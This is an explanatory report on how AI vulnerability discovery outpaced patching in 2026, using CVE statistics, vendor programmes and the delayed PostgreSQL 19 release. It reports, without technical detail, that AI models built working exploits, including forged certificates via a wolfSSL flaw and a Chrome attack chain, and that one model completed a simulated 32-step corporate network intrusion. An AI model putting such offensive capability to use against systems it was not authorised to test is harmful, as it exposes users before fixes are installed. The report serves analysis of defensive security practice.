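# AI Vulnerability Discovery and the Shortage of Patching Capacity in October 2026

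## What was reported in October 2026, and what is the remediation gap?

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use to make the program do something it should not. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw, but it protects only the computers on which someone has installed it. Finding flaws used to take scarce skill and a lot of time. In 2026 AI models greatly reduced both, and software makers, volunteer programmers and corporate security teams began to report that repair could not keep up. AI Weekly, a newsletter about artificial intelligence, reported in the headline of its issue 540, dated 19 October 2026, that AI was finding flaws faster than people could fix them.

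The edition offered three cases. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, by the security journalist Krebs (2026), reports that Microsoft issued fixes for that many vulnerabilities on a single day, 13 October. *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security firm XBOW used a public OpenAI model to build a working attack on Google's Chrome browser in six days, using three flaws that Google has since fixed. The developers of PostgreSQL, an open-source database, were late with version 19 and had withdrawn "about 8 to 10 significant features" from it, according to Eisentraut (2026) in *The reverts will continue until morale improves*.

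AI Weekly summarises what other outlets have published and took no measurements itself, so its headline depends on the cases it cites, which give it mixed support. Microsoft had fixed its 1,400 flaws, and Google had fixed the three in Chrome. Only in the PostgreSQL case did programmers struggle with the fixing itself, and even there Eisentraut, who had worked on some of the withdrawn features, listed weak code and coincidence among the possible causes. The edition also quoted company filings on the strain and advised readers to budget for repair before scanning. Whether that is good advice depends on where flaws are accumulating, since many people handle a flaw between its discovery and the point when it is no longer dangerous.

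### The life of a flaw

In spring 2026, Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library that billions of devices rely on to protect their connections. Anthropic had been running the model over more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model also built an exploit, which is working code or a method that uses a flaw to attack a system. An attacker could use it to forge certificates, the digital credentials by which a browser recognises a genuine website, and set up a fake bank site that would look real to customers. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, describes the case and explains how the company handles what the model finds.

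After a suspected vulnerability is discovered, someone has to verify it. For Anthropic's findings, its own staff or an outside security firm will reproduce the problem, reassess its severity, and check whether a fix already exists. Security teams call this kind of work triage, which means checking reports and deciding which to handle first, later or never. A working exploit makes a report hard to dismiss, but most reports that reach a software project don't include one. Maintainers told Anthropic of a deluge of poor AI-generated reports that they had to read before they could reject them.

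Maintainers review and accept changes to an open-source project, often as volunteers. Once Anthropic has confirmed a flaw, it tells the maintainers privately and keeps the details from everyone else, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. The finder commonly publishes the details 90 days after discovery. If a patch arrives sooner, the finder usually publishes about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it.

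The arrangement depends on outsiders not being able to guess the undisclosed flaw. In September, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quoted a developer who had used his own AI agents to find an exploit before the public patch came out, knowing only roughly what the flaw was about. The programmer Simon Willison concluded that discovery at this speed looks incompatible with how open-source projects embargo new flaws. This is one developer's experience, and other flaws may be harder to guess. But if it is at all typical, the 90 days protect users less than they used to, and a slow fix puts users at more risk.

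Next, somebody writes the fix. According to Anthropic's figures in May, this took two weeks on average for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. Then somebody else reviews the fix, because a bad one can break the program or leave the flaw in place. AI models can write the first draft, but the PostgreSQL developer Haas (2026) explained in *Postgres 19 is late, and it's AI's fault* that these drafts are not always correct and do not always meet a project's standards. People therefore still have to read and approve them.

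Once the fix is approved, the maintainers release it. They may also have to back-patch, which means applying the fix to older supported versions that many users still run. At this stage the flaw usually gets a CVE record, a public entry with a unique number, such as CVE-2026-5194 for the flaw in wolfSSL. Some projects fix flaws without public notice, so a count of CVE records misses part of the repair work. Large companies tend to release fixes on a schedule, as Microsoft does with its monthly batch of security fixes, long known as Patch Tuesday.

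Publication also helps attackers, because a patch and its CVE record point to where the old version is weak. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the maker knows of it or has a fix. An n-day is a public flaw that has a patch, and attackers can still exploit it on systems without the patch. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps the official catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV), which lists flaws that attackers are confirmed to have used. The security firm VulnCheck keeps a larger one.

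The last step is installation, which the maintainers do not control. The wolfSSL patch existed by 22 May, but it did not protect devices whose owners had not received or applied it, and Anthropic was still withholding its full technical analysis. Companies often delay installation deliberately. Krebs notes that security teams frequently have to test updates before deploying them across a network, in case a fix disrupts other software. In November, outages struck Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration within about a week, and press reports collected in *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) suggested that hurried patching was itself breaking things.

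### Two queues

After someone finds a flaw, a maintainer has to release a patch, and then whoever runs the affected system has to install it. A system's backlog is all the flaws that somebody knows about and that still leave it exposed, either because no patch has been released or because the patch has not been installed. The remediation gap is the rate at which this backlog grows, which equals the rate at which people and machines find flaws minus the rate at which people fix them and install the fixes.

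Releasing more fixes does not narrow the overall gap unless organisations also install more of them. Let F be the number of real flaws found in a month, R the number for which maintainers release a fix, and I the number of those fixes that a particular organisation installs. The maintainers' queue grows by F − R and the installation queue by R − I, so together they leave a gap of F − I, which does not depend on R. With invented figures of 100 for F, 90 for R and 60 for I, the first queue grows by 10 a month and the second by 30. If the maintainers hire more programmers and fix all 100 flaws, their queue stops growing, but an organisation that still installs 60 fixes a month has an installation queue that grows by 40, and the total gap is unchanged.

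Real queues are more complicated than this. One update can carry hundreds of patches, so the number of flaws is a poor guide to the hours of work, and no organisation runs all the world's software. But one queue does depend on the other. Daniel Bechenea, a manager at the security company Pentest-Tools, described this dependence in ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery*. He said that when makers scan their own products continuously, the result is "more patches, shipped faster", but the organisations that use those products don't deploy the patches any faster as a result.

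AI Weekly's headline combines the two queues, but its claim can be true of one and false of the other. PostgreSQL's problem was in the maintainers' queue, where the people who approve changes had more reports than they could comfortably handle, regardless of what the database's users did about installation. Microsoft's October update is evidence about the installation queue, because every patch became a job for somebody else on the day it came out. The update reveals very little about the queue inside Microsoft, since a company could release a record number of fixes in a month whether it was catching up or falling further behind. Richard Boyce, a reader commenting on Krebs's article, wondered how big the backlog was by now and whether the record meant only that more people were working through it.

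Two days after the newsletter appeared, flaws came to light in PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on. Patches existed, but some site operators judged that they could not install them before attackers struck and took their sites offline, according to EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders' Patch Window* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Writing fixes faster would not have helped those operators that week, because the delay was in installation.

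Companies that scan their own code with Anthropic's tools were patching faster than open-source projects. Anthropic attributed this largely to companies being able to assign their own programmers to the fixes, whereas open-source fixes usually have to go through volunteers and the disclosure process.

Discovery reveals flaws that already exist in software. Melissa Hathaway argued in an article whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI is exposing decades of accumulated debt, left by an industry that put quick release ahead of secure engineering. On that view, the backlog can grow even if the software gets no worse or improves. The danger is that attackers could find the same flaws and exploit them before the software's maker has patched them. Anthropic expected many companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview before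 long.

The advice to pay for repair before scanning is sensible up to a point for an organisation that writes its own software, since scanning adds to the queue of flaws its maintainers have to fix. But delaying the scan leaves the flaws in place for others to find. An organisation that mostly runs other people's software has less of a choice, because its suppliers send patches whether or not it scans anything. It can still use the part of the advice about funding repair, by paying for the testing and installation of those patches.

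### From April to October 2026

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April but did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 partners access to the model so they could fix their code before attackers had anything similar. The partners included companies whose software much of the internet depends on. Anthropic said no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of such a model. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. ITPro reported that the model completed the attack in three out of ten runs, and that no earlier model had completed it.

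At least one software maker was able to keep up early on with patching the flaws the model helped it find. Mozilla said in April that the model had helped it find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in a single release of Firefox, a figure repeated in Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos*.

Restricting Mythos Preview did not keep large-scale discovery restricted for long, as rivals announced their own systems within weeks. OpenAI announced Daybreak on 11 May, with launch partners including Cloudflare, Cisco and Oracle, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. Daybreak combined OpenAI's models with its coding agent, Codex, to find flaws, check fixes and get patches out faster. A day later Microsoft presented a system codenamed MDASH (multi-model agentic scanning harness), which uses several models and sets more than 100 specialised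 AI agents to work on the same code. Microsoft credited it with finding 16 new flaws in the networking and login parts of Windows, as reported in The Decoder's *Microsoft pits more than 100 AI agents against each other*. Some of the people behind MDASH had earlier won a US government contest with a program that found and patched flaws on its own, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026).

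The complaint in AI Weekly's headline dates from the same spring. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that progress in software security had once depended on how fast people could find flaws and now depended on how fast they could verify, disclose and patch them. Some maintainers had asked it to slow its reports down. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026) paraphrased OpenAI as saying on 22 June that its models found flaws faster than defenders could fix them and that patching was the new bottleneck. Both companies sell tools for this problem, which is a reason to want other evidence, but both also changed what they did. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced a move beyond discovery to automating the whole path to a patch. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) introduced a companion programme in which human security engineers review the AI's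 findings and help open-source maintainers with the repairs.

The increase in reported flaws reached all Windows users over the summer. The number of flaws covered by Microsoft's monthly update rose from 169 in April to 622 in July, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*, and then to 1,400 in October. The US government set up a clearing house called Gold Eagle to coordinate finding and fixing flaws. On 30 September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Eisentraut's post on the PostgreSQL withdrawals followed on 9 October, and Microsoft's record update on 13 October. AI Weekly's edition came out on 19 October, two days before Haas first published his own explanation of the delay.

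By then the surge in vulnerabilities had a popular name, "Vulnpocalypse". The term predates Mythos Preview: Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wrote on 8 April that security insiders had been using it for months. The security specialist Anton Chuvakin's definition, quoted in Cybersecurity Compass' *Vulnpocalypse Confirmed*, covers a sudden jump in the number of vulnerabilities, the exploitation that follows and the resulting damage. A month of record patches is evidence only of the jump in vulnerabilities. Other names were also in use. The Wall Street Journal had used "Bugmageddon" by 13 April, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used "vulnerability patch wave" in May, and by 18 November Hendrix and Faler had counted at least 25 names.

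Some people who had to deal with the flood disliked the label. Lindsey Cerkovnik, then a branch chief for vulnerability response at CISA, told the Black Hat security conference in August about a presenter who wanted to drop the word because it was "just not accurate". Her own objection was that people find it harder to act on a serious threat when its name is a joke and the talk around it makes it sound unsolvable.

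## How many more flaws are being found, and how much of the rise is due to AI?

Software makers and security organisations published about four times as many CVE records in October 2026 as in October 2025. *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset that the research group Epoch AI compiles from the CVE programme's files, contains 17,004 records for that month and 4,235 for a year earlier. January's total was almost the same as the previous January's, and the total did not start rising every month until May. The forecast in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) extends the trend in records published up to 30 April, and the table compares it with Epoch AI's monthly totals.

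| Month | Published in 2025 | Published in 2026 | Forecast made in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,249 | 4,275 | – |
| February | 3,671 | 4,417 | – |
| March | 3,993 | 5,923 | – |
| April | 4,028 | 5,650 | – |
| May | 3,977 | 6,824 | 5,326 |
| June | 3,672 | 7,815 | 5,498 |
| July | 3,725 | 9,757 | 5,761 |
| August | 3,498 | 12,252 | 5,499 |
| September | 4,312 | 14,924 | 5,736 |
| October | 4,235 | 17,004 | 5,784 |

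Other counts have also risen, but by different amounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Its count roughly doubled, whereas Epoch AI's nearly tripled between the same months, presumably because the two groups select or date the records differently. The US National Vulnerability Database held 45,207 flaws for the year by 27 July, as The Next Web reported in *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). By 25 October it held 88,770, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026), which took the figure directly from the database. The database gained almost as many records in those 90 days as in the year up to 27 July.

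Talos, the security research unit of the network company Cisco, put the rise at 105% from a year earlier in a post on 20 October, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Epoch AI's combined totals for January to September give the same percentage, so Talos was probably comparing the year to date with the same period a year earlier. The rise was much steeper by autumn, at about 300% for October alone.

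VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records for 2026 by 13 November, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *100.000 CVEs*. CVE.ICU counted 48,150 in all of 2025.

More vulnerability records have been published in 2026 than forecasters expected, although one forecast included a wide range. In February FIRST, an international association of security response teams, gave a median forecast of 59,427 records for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). Spread evenly over the year, that median implies about 19,800 records by the end of April, and the actual number was about 20,300. Gamblin reported a 46% overshoot by then, but he measured it against a February figure of 43,757, well below the median that SecureWorld gave. In June FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000,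 which the actual total passed in mid-September. At the end of September Greig reported that experts were projecting 96,000, and the total passed that by mid-November. If publication continues at the rate of the first three weeks of November, the year will end at roughly 124,000 records, above the top of FIRST's February interval.

On 2 November, *AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026) quoted a post on X that claimed people had found 3% of all the critical software flaws in recorded history in the past month, and that this year's 100,000 or so new flaws would add about 26% to the all-time total. Schneier agreed that it was "a new world out there", but he didn't check the figures.

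The 3% figure is plausible. Epoch AI's data start in 2020 and contain about 22,900 records rated critical up to the end of October, of which 1,610 (7%) date from October. The true share must be lower, because the dataset leaves out everything before 2020 and has no severity rating for more than 36,000 records from 2020 to 2023. The share would be 3% if there were about 54,000 critical flaws on record in total, which is possible.

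The 26% figure is too low. Gamblin's analysis used a 1 May snapshot of 329,934 CVE records. About 310,000 of those were published before 2026, so 100,000 more would be an increase of 32%. At November's pace, the year would add 40%.

The post's main weakness is its use of the word "found", because the records give each flaw's publication date, which can be long after its discovery.

### What a count of CVE records measures

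Many of the flaws found in 2026 were still missing from the CVE count in the autumn because their finders were keeping them private until a fix was ready. Anthropic, for example, had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, but VulnCheck could match only 126 of them to published records by the middle of the year. Not every finding turns out to be a real flaw. Still, the CVE total understates discovery, and it will keep rising for some time even if nobody finds anything new.

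The total can also rise without any new discoveries. CVE numbering authorities, which are mostly software makers and security organisations, issue the records, and a change in one authority's practice can shift the worldwide total. The Linux project became an authority in February 2024 and began to issue records for thousands of bug fixes in older versions, which pushed up the totals for 2024 and 2025. GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, issued 785 records in the first four months of 2025 and 4,313 in the same months of 2026. That increase made up more than half of the year-on-year growth in the total. Gamblin explained that GitHub had enlarged its team and was assigning CVE numbers to advisories it had published earlier without them. VulnCheck, which issues numbers for flaws that no other authority has claimed, went from 26 records to 837. Gamblin concluded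 in May that the growth was "not a vulnerability explosion."

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, instead called better AI models the most likely explanation for the increase in GitHub's numbers in *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026). He quoted Madison Oliver Ficorilli of GitHub, who said that no reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume and no project for more than about 7%. Her figures rule out one person or one tool as the source of the surge. They don't settle the dispute with Gamblin, because a clean-up of old advisories from thousands of projects would be spread just as widely. Garrity also said that the reports people sent to VulnCheck were worthless AI output at the start of the year but had become noticeably better. That is some evidence of new discovery, but those reports are a small part of the total.

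Chrome is a much clearer case. Its security team fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). Early in the year, the team had built a system that used Google's Gemini model to search Chrome's code for flaws. One of the first it found had been in the code for more than 13 years and could let an attacker who had already taken over one part of the browser read files on the user's computer. The team then gave the system a knowledge base of Chrome's past CVEs and full history of code changes, added a second AI agent to criticise the first one's findings, and began to scan the same code several times, because a model can find different flaws on different runs.

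Google's own staff and tools found most of the flaws fixed in one recent Chrome update, The Next Web noted. These flaws are counted publicly because Google discloses every security bug that reaches the main version of Chrome, whoever found it. So when Google searches its own code harder, the world's CVE total goes up, though the browser is no less safe. Google hasn't published how many of the 1,072 bugs AI found. Outside reports rose too, and by March the Chrome team had received more of them than in all of 2025.

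Other companies could find just as many flaws but add very few to the CVE statistics. Cloud providers often fix flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE number, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). Even Google's count omits the flaws that its AI tools catch before release, more than 20 in May. Fixes also don't always get their own records. Mozilla issued only 176 CVE records in total in the first four months of the year, so at least 95 of the 271 Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview had helped it fix had no separate record by the end of April.

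### How researchers attribute a flaw to AI

A CVE record has no standard field to show that AI found the flaw, so researchers have to look for other signs. The most direct is the credit in a software maker's advisory, which usually names whoever reported the flaw. Sometimes the finder mentions an AI tool there or in an article. Since April, Garrity has used such credits to keep a public list of flaws found by Anthropic's researchers and models. For VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2026, he combined his record of flaws from Project Glasswing with data from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative and counted 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). That is about 3% of Epoch AI's records for those six months.

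The true number must be higher, since the method detects only flaws whose finders said publicly that they had used AI, which they don't have to do. A company that scans its own code can publish the fix without explaining how it found the flaw, and a freelance researcher may consider an AI model just another tool and not mention it. The first half of the year is also a poor guide to the second. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) pointed out that none of the big AI search programmes ran for the full six months.

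A discovery can be hard to classify even when the researcher openly credits AI. Naveen Sunkavally, a security researcher, found a serious flaw in ActiveMQ, an open-source program that passes messages between other programs, after giving Anthropic's Claude a couple of basic prompts. He described the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". VulnCheck counts AI-assisted discoveries, which would include this one. A count limited to flaws that AI found without human direction would be smaller, but there is no agreed way to separate the two categories.

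Credits to a single company are an even poorer guide to AI's overall contribution. VulnCheck had traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total, but many other researchers and companies were by then searching code with AI tools, including Anthropic's own models. Cornelißen quotes Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, who said that AI-assisted searching was driving "a majority of what we're seeing".

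Bressers gave an expert's judgement, and he works for a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. There are two indirect ways to check it. Garrity looked for software makers whose output of CVE records had suddenly jumped. By May, Chrome's output was up 563% on the same part of 2025, Apache's 170% and Mozilla's 157%. He suspected AI was behind Chrome's increase but had no confirmation, and SecurityWeek reported at the time that it was unclear which model Google might have used. The Chrome team's account in July showed he was right about the AI. However, this method cannot distinguish new discoveries from a change in record-keeping, as GitHub's 476% increase shows.

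The other check is to compare the actual totals with Gamblin's May forecast. He trained his model on data that already included GitHub's and VulnCheck's extra records, and he assumed that everyone would keep publishing as they had in the spring. He forecast about 33,600 new records from May to October, but there were about 68,600. The excess of 35,000, or 51% of all records in those six months, is a rough measure of whatever changed after April.

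AI-assisted discovery is the most obvious explanation for most of the excess. The large programmes began in April and May, which fits the timing of the rise, and several of the companies with steep increases have confirmed that they used AI to search their code. But the excess also includes the effects of any other changes since the spring. For example, GitHub may have sped up its clean-up of old advisories. Programmers are also writing more code with AI assistants, and DefectDojo, which sells software for managing vulnerabilities, argues that more code written faster means more flaws to find. In that case, AI would be causing some of the flaws as well as helping to find them. Talos instead emphasises decades of old code, where it believes AI models are finding familiar types of flaw more efficiently but have not discovered a new type.

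FIRST also named AI tools as the main cause when it raised its forecast in June, but it added that new cataloguing had inflated the total (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026). Taken together, the evidence suggests that growth was modest until April and owed much to better record-keeping, and that AI has probably caused most of the rise since then. That would put AI's share of all new records at around half or less. Nobody has confirmed this flaw by flaw, and nobody can, because the records have no standard label for flaws found with AI.

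### Which flaws AI finds

The share of flaws that are serious has risen along with the total, at least by the usual measure, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS scores each flaw from 0 to 10, depending on such things as how complicated an attack would be and what access the attacker needs first. A score of 7 or more counts as high and 9 or more as critical. In Epoch AI's data, 41% of the records from October 2025 were high or critical, compared with 50% a year later. The number of serious flaws therefore grew almost fivefold while the total grew fourfold. The scores come mainly from the organisations that issue the records, and those organisations don't all score flaws the same way.

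Google Threat Intelligence Group examined flaws disclosed from January 2025 to August 2026 and compared those that AI had probably discovered with the rest. Half of the AI-found flaws allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs of their choice on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the other flaws. For example, an AI agent from the company Hacktron discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote support software that let an attacker run commands without logging in.

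The researchers also applied Google's own risk ratings, which are separate from CVSS. They rated 39% of the AI-found flaws as low risk and 58% as medium, compared with 69% low and 28% medium for the others. The AI-found flaws were therefore more serious on average, as Markovic's heading for these results states, but they were no more likely to be rated above medium, at about 3% in both groups. Google rates few flaws of any origin as high risk. It rated 131 as high in January and 350 in August, or 3% of August's disclosures, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*.

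It is hard to tell how reliable this comparison is, because Markovic gives the percentages without the number of flaws behind them. A difference between 50% and 26% is much weaker evidence if the AI group contains a few dozen flaws than if it contains a thousand. The group is also unlikely to be typical of everything AI finds. People who use AI to find a way into widely used software have good reason to say they used AI, but they may not mention it when they report a minor flaw, which could then be counted in the comparison group.

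Google's researchers offered a further explanation, which is that research programmes tend to direct AI agents at infrastructure and at the boundaries between ordinary users and administrators, where a flaw is likely to be serious. A human expert who searched only there would also find an unusual share of dangerous flaws. If companies scan all their ordinary code with AI, as the Chrome team has begun to do, the share of AI-found flaws that allow remote code execution may well fall even as the number of them rises.

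## Why does fixing a flaw take longer than finding one?

Someone looking for flaws needs to find only one input that makes a program misbehave, and can run more searches by paying for more computing power. The programmer who fixes the flaw has to work out why it happens and change the code without breaking anything that relies on it. Then somebody else who knows that part of the program has to check the change. Few people can do this, and a project can't train more of them in a few months.

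PostgreSQL 19 is the best-documented case of the resulting strain. Its developers work largely in public, and two senior ones, Haas and Eisentraut, published explanations of what went wrong. Neither timed individual discoveries or fixes. Haas believes AI has made both finding and fixing flaws easier, but finding much more so. He bases this on a record of the developers' code changes.

The PostgreSQL project normally releases one major version a year. Developers stop adding features on 8 April and spend the following months testing and correcting the new version. According to Haas, the finished version had come out between mid-September and mid-October every year for the past decade. At the end of August 2026, the schedule in the PostgreSQL wiki's *PostgreSQL 19 Open Items* still had no release date.

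### Haas's commit counts

A commit is a change that a programmer has entered into a project's code. In PostgreSQL, only a group of trusted developers, the committers, can make commits, so every fix must go through one of them. They keep the code in parallel copies called branches. The main branch is for future versions, and each version that the project supports or is about to release has its own branch. Haas counted the commits made between 8 April and 25 September in both 2025 and 2026.

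| Commits, 8 April to 25 September | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main branch | 1,037 | 1,443 | +39% |
| Upcoming release (version 18, then 19) | 724 | 1,169 | +61% |
| Main branch only | 313 | 274 | −12% |
| Previous release (version 17, then 18) | 248 | 433 | +75% |

The third row is the first minus the second. This assumes that every change to the upcoming release also went into the main branch, which is the project's usual practice. Changes to the main branch alone are mostly work on the following year's version, and there were slightly fewer of them in 2026. The committers made 39% more changes than the year before, but the whole increase went into the version they were trying to finish.

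Some of those changes corrected or removed features that were new in version 19. The last row is better evidence about old flaws, because version 18 was already in use by April 2026 and a change to it usually corrects something users already had. Haas considered whether committers had simply made more mistakes in 2026, but doubted that anyone on the project thought this was the main cause. The last row supports him, because mistakes in version 19's new features could not have led to changes in version 18.

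Old flaws account for less than half of the increase, though. The upcoming release received 445 more changes than in 2025. If every fix to the previous release also went into the upcoming one, version 19, then 185 of the extra changes went into both releases and 260 went only into version 19.

These counts don't show who or what found each bug. Haas attributes the rise to the huge number of people now reporting bugs they found with large language models. As a committer, he is in a good position to judge, but he doesn't say what share of the fixes began with such reports.

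A separate count suggests that the committers' workload was growing before the flood of reports. In *The numbers of Postgres 19*, Parragi (2026) counted 3,787 commits during the development of version 19, compared with between 1,990 and 2,818 for each version from 11 to 18. Version 19 had at least 969 more than version 18, over twice the increase that Haas found in the upcoming release by 25 September. The delay added some weeks of commits, but part of the increase probably came before April, while developers were still adding features. Patch submissions, which somebody has to review, had also risen steadily, from 3,251 for version 11 to 8,478 for version 19.

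### Why the backlog can grow while fixing speeds up

As with Microsoft's October update, a large number of fixes doesn't necessarily mean a smaller backlog. For the flaws that a project itself has to fix, the rule is:

new backlog = old backlog + flaws confirmed − flaws fixed

Suppose a project starts a quarter with 20 confirmed flaws, confirms 50 more and fixes 30. It ends the quarter with a backlog of 40, even if 30 is the most it has ever fixed in a quarter. These numbers are invented, but PostgreSQL may well have been in a similar position in 2026.

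PostgreSQL releases scheduled updates for its supported versions about every three months. The May update fixed 11 security vulnerabilities and over 60 other bugs, according to a summary on daily.dev. In August, the PostgreSQL Global Development Group (2026), which publishes the database, announced fixes for 28 vulnerabilities and over 110 other bugs. The group's 12 November update fixed 52 vulnerabilities and over 140 other bugs.

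*PostgreSQL 19 延期发布背后的开源协作新常态* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of an InfoWorld article, reports 44 security issues in PostgreSQL from January to September 2026, more than in the previous four years combined. The November update alone fixed more than that. Many of the flaws were too serious to leave for later. Of the 28 that the project fixed in August, 18 had a CVSS score of 7 or more.

The updates give only the last term of the rule. PostgreSQL normally announces a security flaw when it releases the fix, so outsiders can't see how many confirmed flaws are waiting. However, the CVE numbers suggest that some of the flaws fixed in November were already waiting in August. Six of them have numbers from the same range as those fixed in August, while the others come from a much later series. For example, the August update fixed CVE-2026-16238 and CVE-2026-16239, but CVE-2026-16237 and CVE-2026-16240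 weren't fixed until November.

The developers had probably confirmed some or all of these six flaws by August and needed another three months to release the fixes. The CVE numbers don't prove this, because an organisation can reserve them in advance. Two of the six flaws let someone with an ordinary database account run code of their choice.

Confirming flaws and rejecting false reports also take time away from fixing, because the same experienced people often do both jobs. Projects other than PostgreSQL face this burden too. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped accepting vulnerability reports in July to get some rest.

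### Forty small fixes

On 9 October Eisentraut explained how even trivial bugs could overwhelm the developers. Some of the features they withdrew had serious design faults that would have been hard to correct in time, but many of the bugs were fairly harmless and appeared only in unusual situations. In the past, people would have found these much later, and the developers would have fixed them gradually over the next five years. With AI-assisted review, a developer could face about forty bug reports at once. Each might need only three new lines of code on average, but there was also "a fixed overhead to dealing with each of these", and the developers ran out of time.

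Suppose each of the forty reports takes ten minutes of coding and three hours of review and testing. The coding would take 6 hours and 40 minutes in total, and the review and testing would take 120 hours. Together that is nearly 127 hours, or more than three weeks of one person's work. If an AI model did all the coding instantly, the total would fall to 120 hours, a saving of about 5%.

Halving the time for review and testing would save 47%, even if people still wrote all the code. But AI-written fixes would save nothing if each took ten minutes longer to review than a colleague's. That could easily happen, since Haas reports that the drafts are sometimes wrong or don't follow the project's standards. Unless AI can also take over some of the review, it will do little to shorten a list like this one. AI could save much more on a flaw that required a major redesign, where writing the code might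 take weeks.

When the reports arrive matters as well as how much work they take in total. If the forty reports in the example were spread over five years, they would take about 25 hours a year, which a developer could fit in around other work. The project put out the first public test release of version 19 on 4 June and hoped to release the finished product by October.

The overhead is large partly because PostgreSQL lets users combine almost any feature with any other, which Eisentraut counts as one of the database's attractions. In his example, a new kind of query might have to work with a custom data type built out of other custom types, in a table that someone has detached from a larger table and reattached with its columns in a different order. A view might use that table, and a function that runs automatically might use the view. Nobody can test all such combinations by hand or even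 list them. AI-assisted fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs, can quickly find a combination that fails, but the person who fixes it has to avoid breaking the others.

Back-patching adds work. Until 12 November the project supported five older versions, 14 to 18. The code around a flaw may differ between versions, so a fix that is safe in one can cause problems in another.

The August update fixed a bug of this kind, which the previous round of updates had introduced. A standby server, which keeps a live copy of the database, could get stuck. The bug affected only versions 14, 15 and 16, and only when the standby was copying from a server that had not yet received the same update. The project also skipped version 18.5 because a change had broken something that previously worked. Reviewers could get through their lists faster by checking less, but mistakes like these would probably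 become more common, and each would need another fix.

### Why so many features came out so late

According to Eisentraut, many senior developers were busy with security fixes between April and August, so they had less time to give version 19 the extra review and testing that a new version usually gets while the public tries it out. They returned to version 19 after the August security update and found many new problems, only weeks before they hoped to release it. Haas gives essentially the same explanation.

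Other programmers could not simply take over. Each unsolved problem on the wiki's list has an owner, by default the committer who entered the faulty change. At the end of August, the list named Eisentraut as the owner of at least three problems with property graphs, a feature for querying data as a network of linked items.

On 25 August Haas asked the other developers whether they should remove any of six new features that had already needed many corrections. Postgres Weekly (2026) reported that he had used Anthropic's Claude to help judge which additions were "the scariest". His mailing-list thread, *scary patch contest*, cited 17 fixes for property graphs and seven for a much smaller feature that imports statistics from another server, including one for a syntax error. Haas wrote that none of the features had been as robust as the developers would have liked when they were added, but that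 this didn't mean they were still broken. He took no firm position on what to do.

The developers withdrew three of the six features and kept three, but they could not choose which by counting bugs alone. They withdrew property graphs, although Haas had described the bugs in that feature as less severe. They kept REPACK, a command that reclaims wasted disk space, although it had needed 28 fixes and some of its faults could have destroyed data, according to 李. Claude could help draw up the list, but people who understood the design still had to decide what was safe to release.

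They also withdrew features that weren't on Haas's list, including a pair of commands for merging and splitting the sections of a large table. The developers' commit message, quoted in Command Prompt's *Two features just left PostgreSQL 19*, cites "multiple design issues" that they could no longer fix in time for version 19. Withdrawing a feature takes work too. The developers had to undo 47 commits to remove property graphs and another 14 to remove the merge and split commands.

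By Eisentraut's count, the developers withdrew about 8 to 10 significant features, when one might be normal. In its announcement of 24 September, which appears in Releasebot's *Postgresql Release Notes* (2026), the project defended the withdrawals by saying that the database had to be reliable and its release dates predictable. Eisentraut thought another two months of concentrated work might have fixed the smaller problems, but he conceded that nobody knows in advance how long such a list will be.

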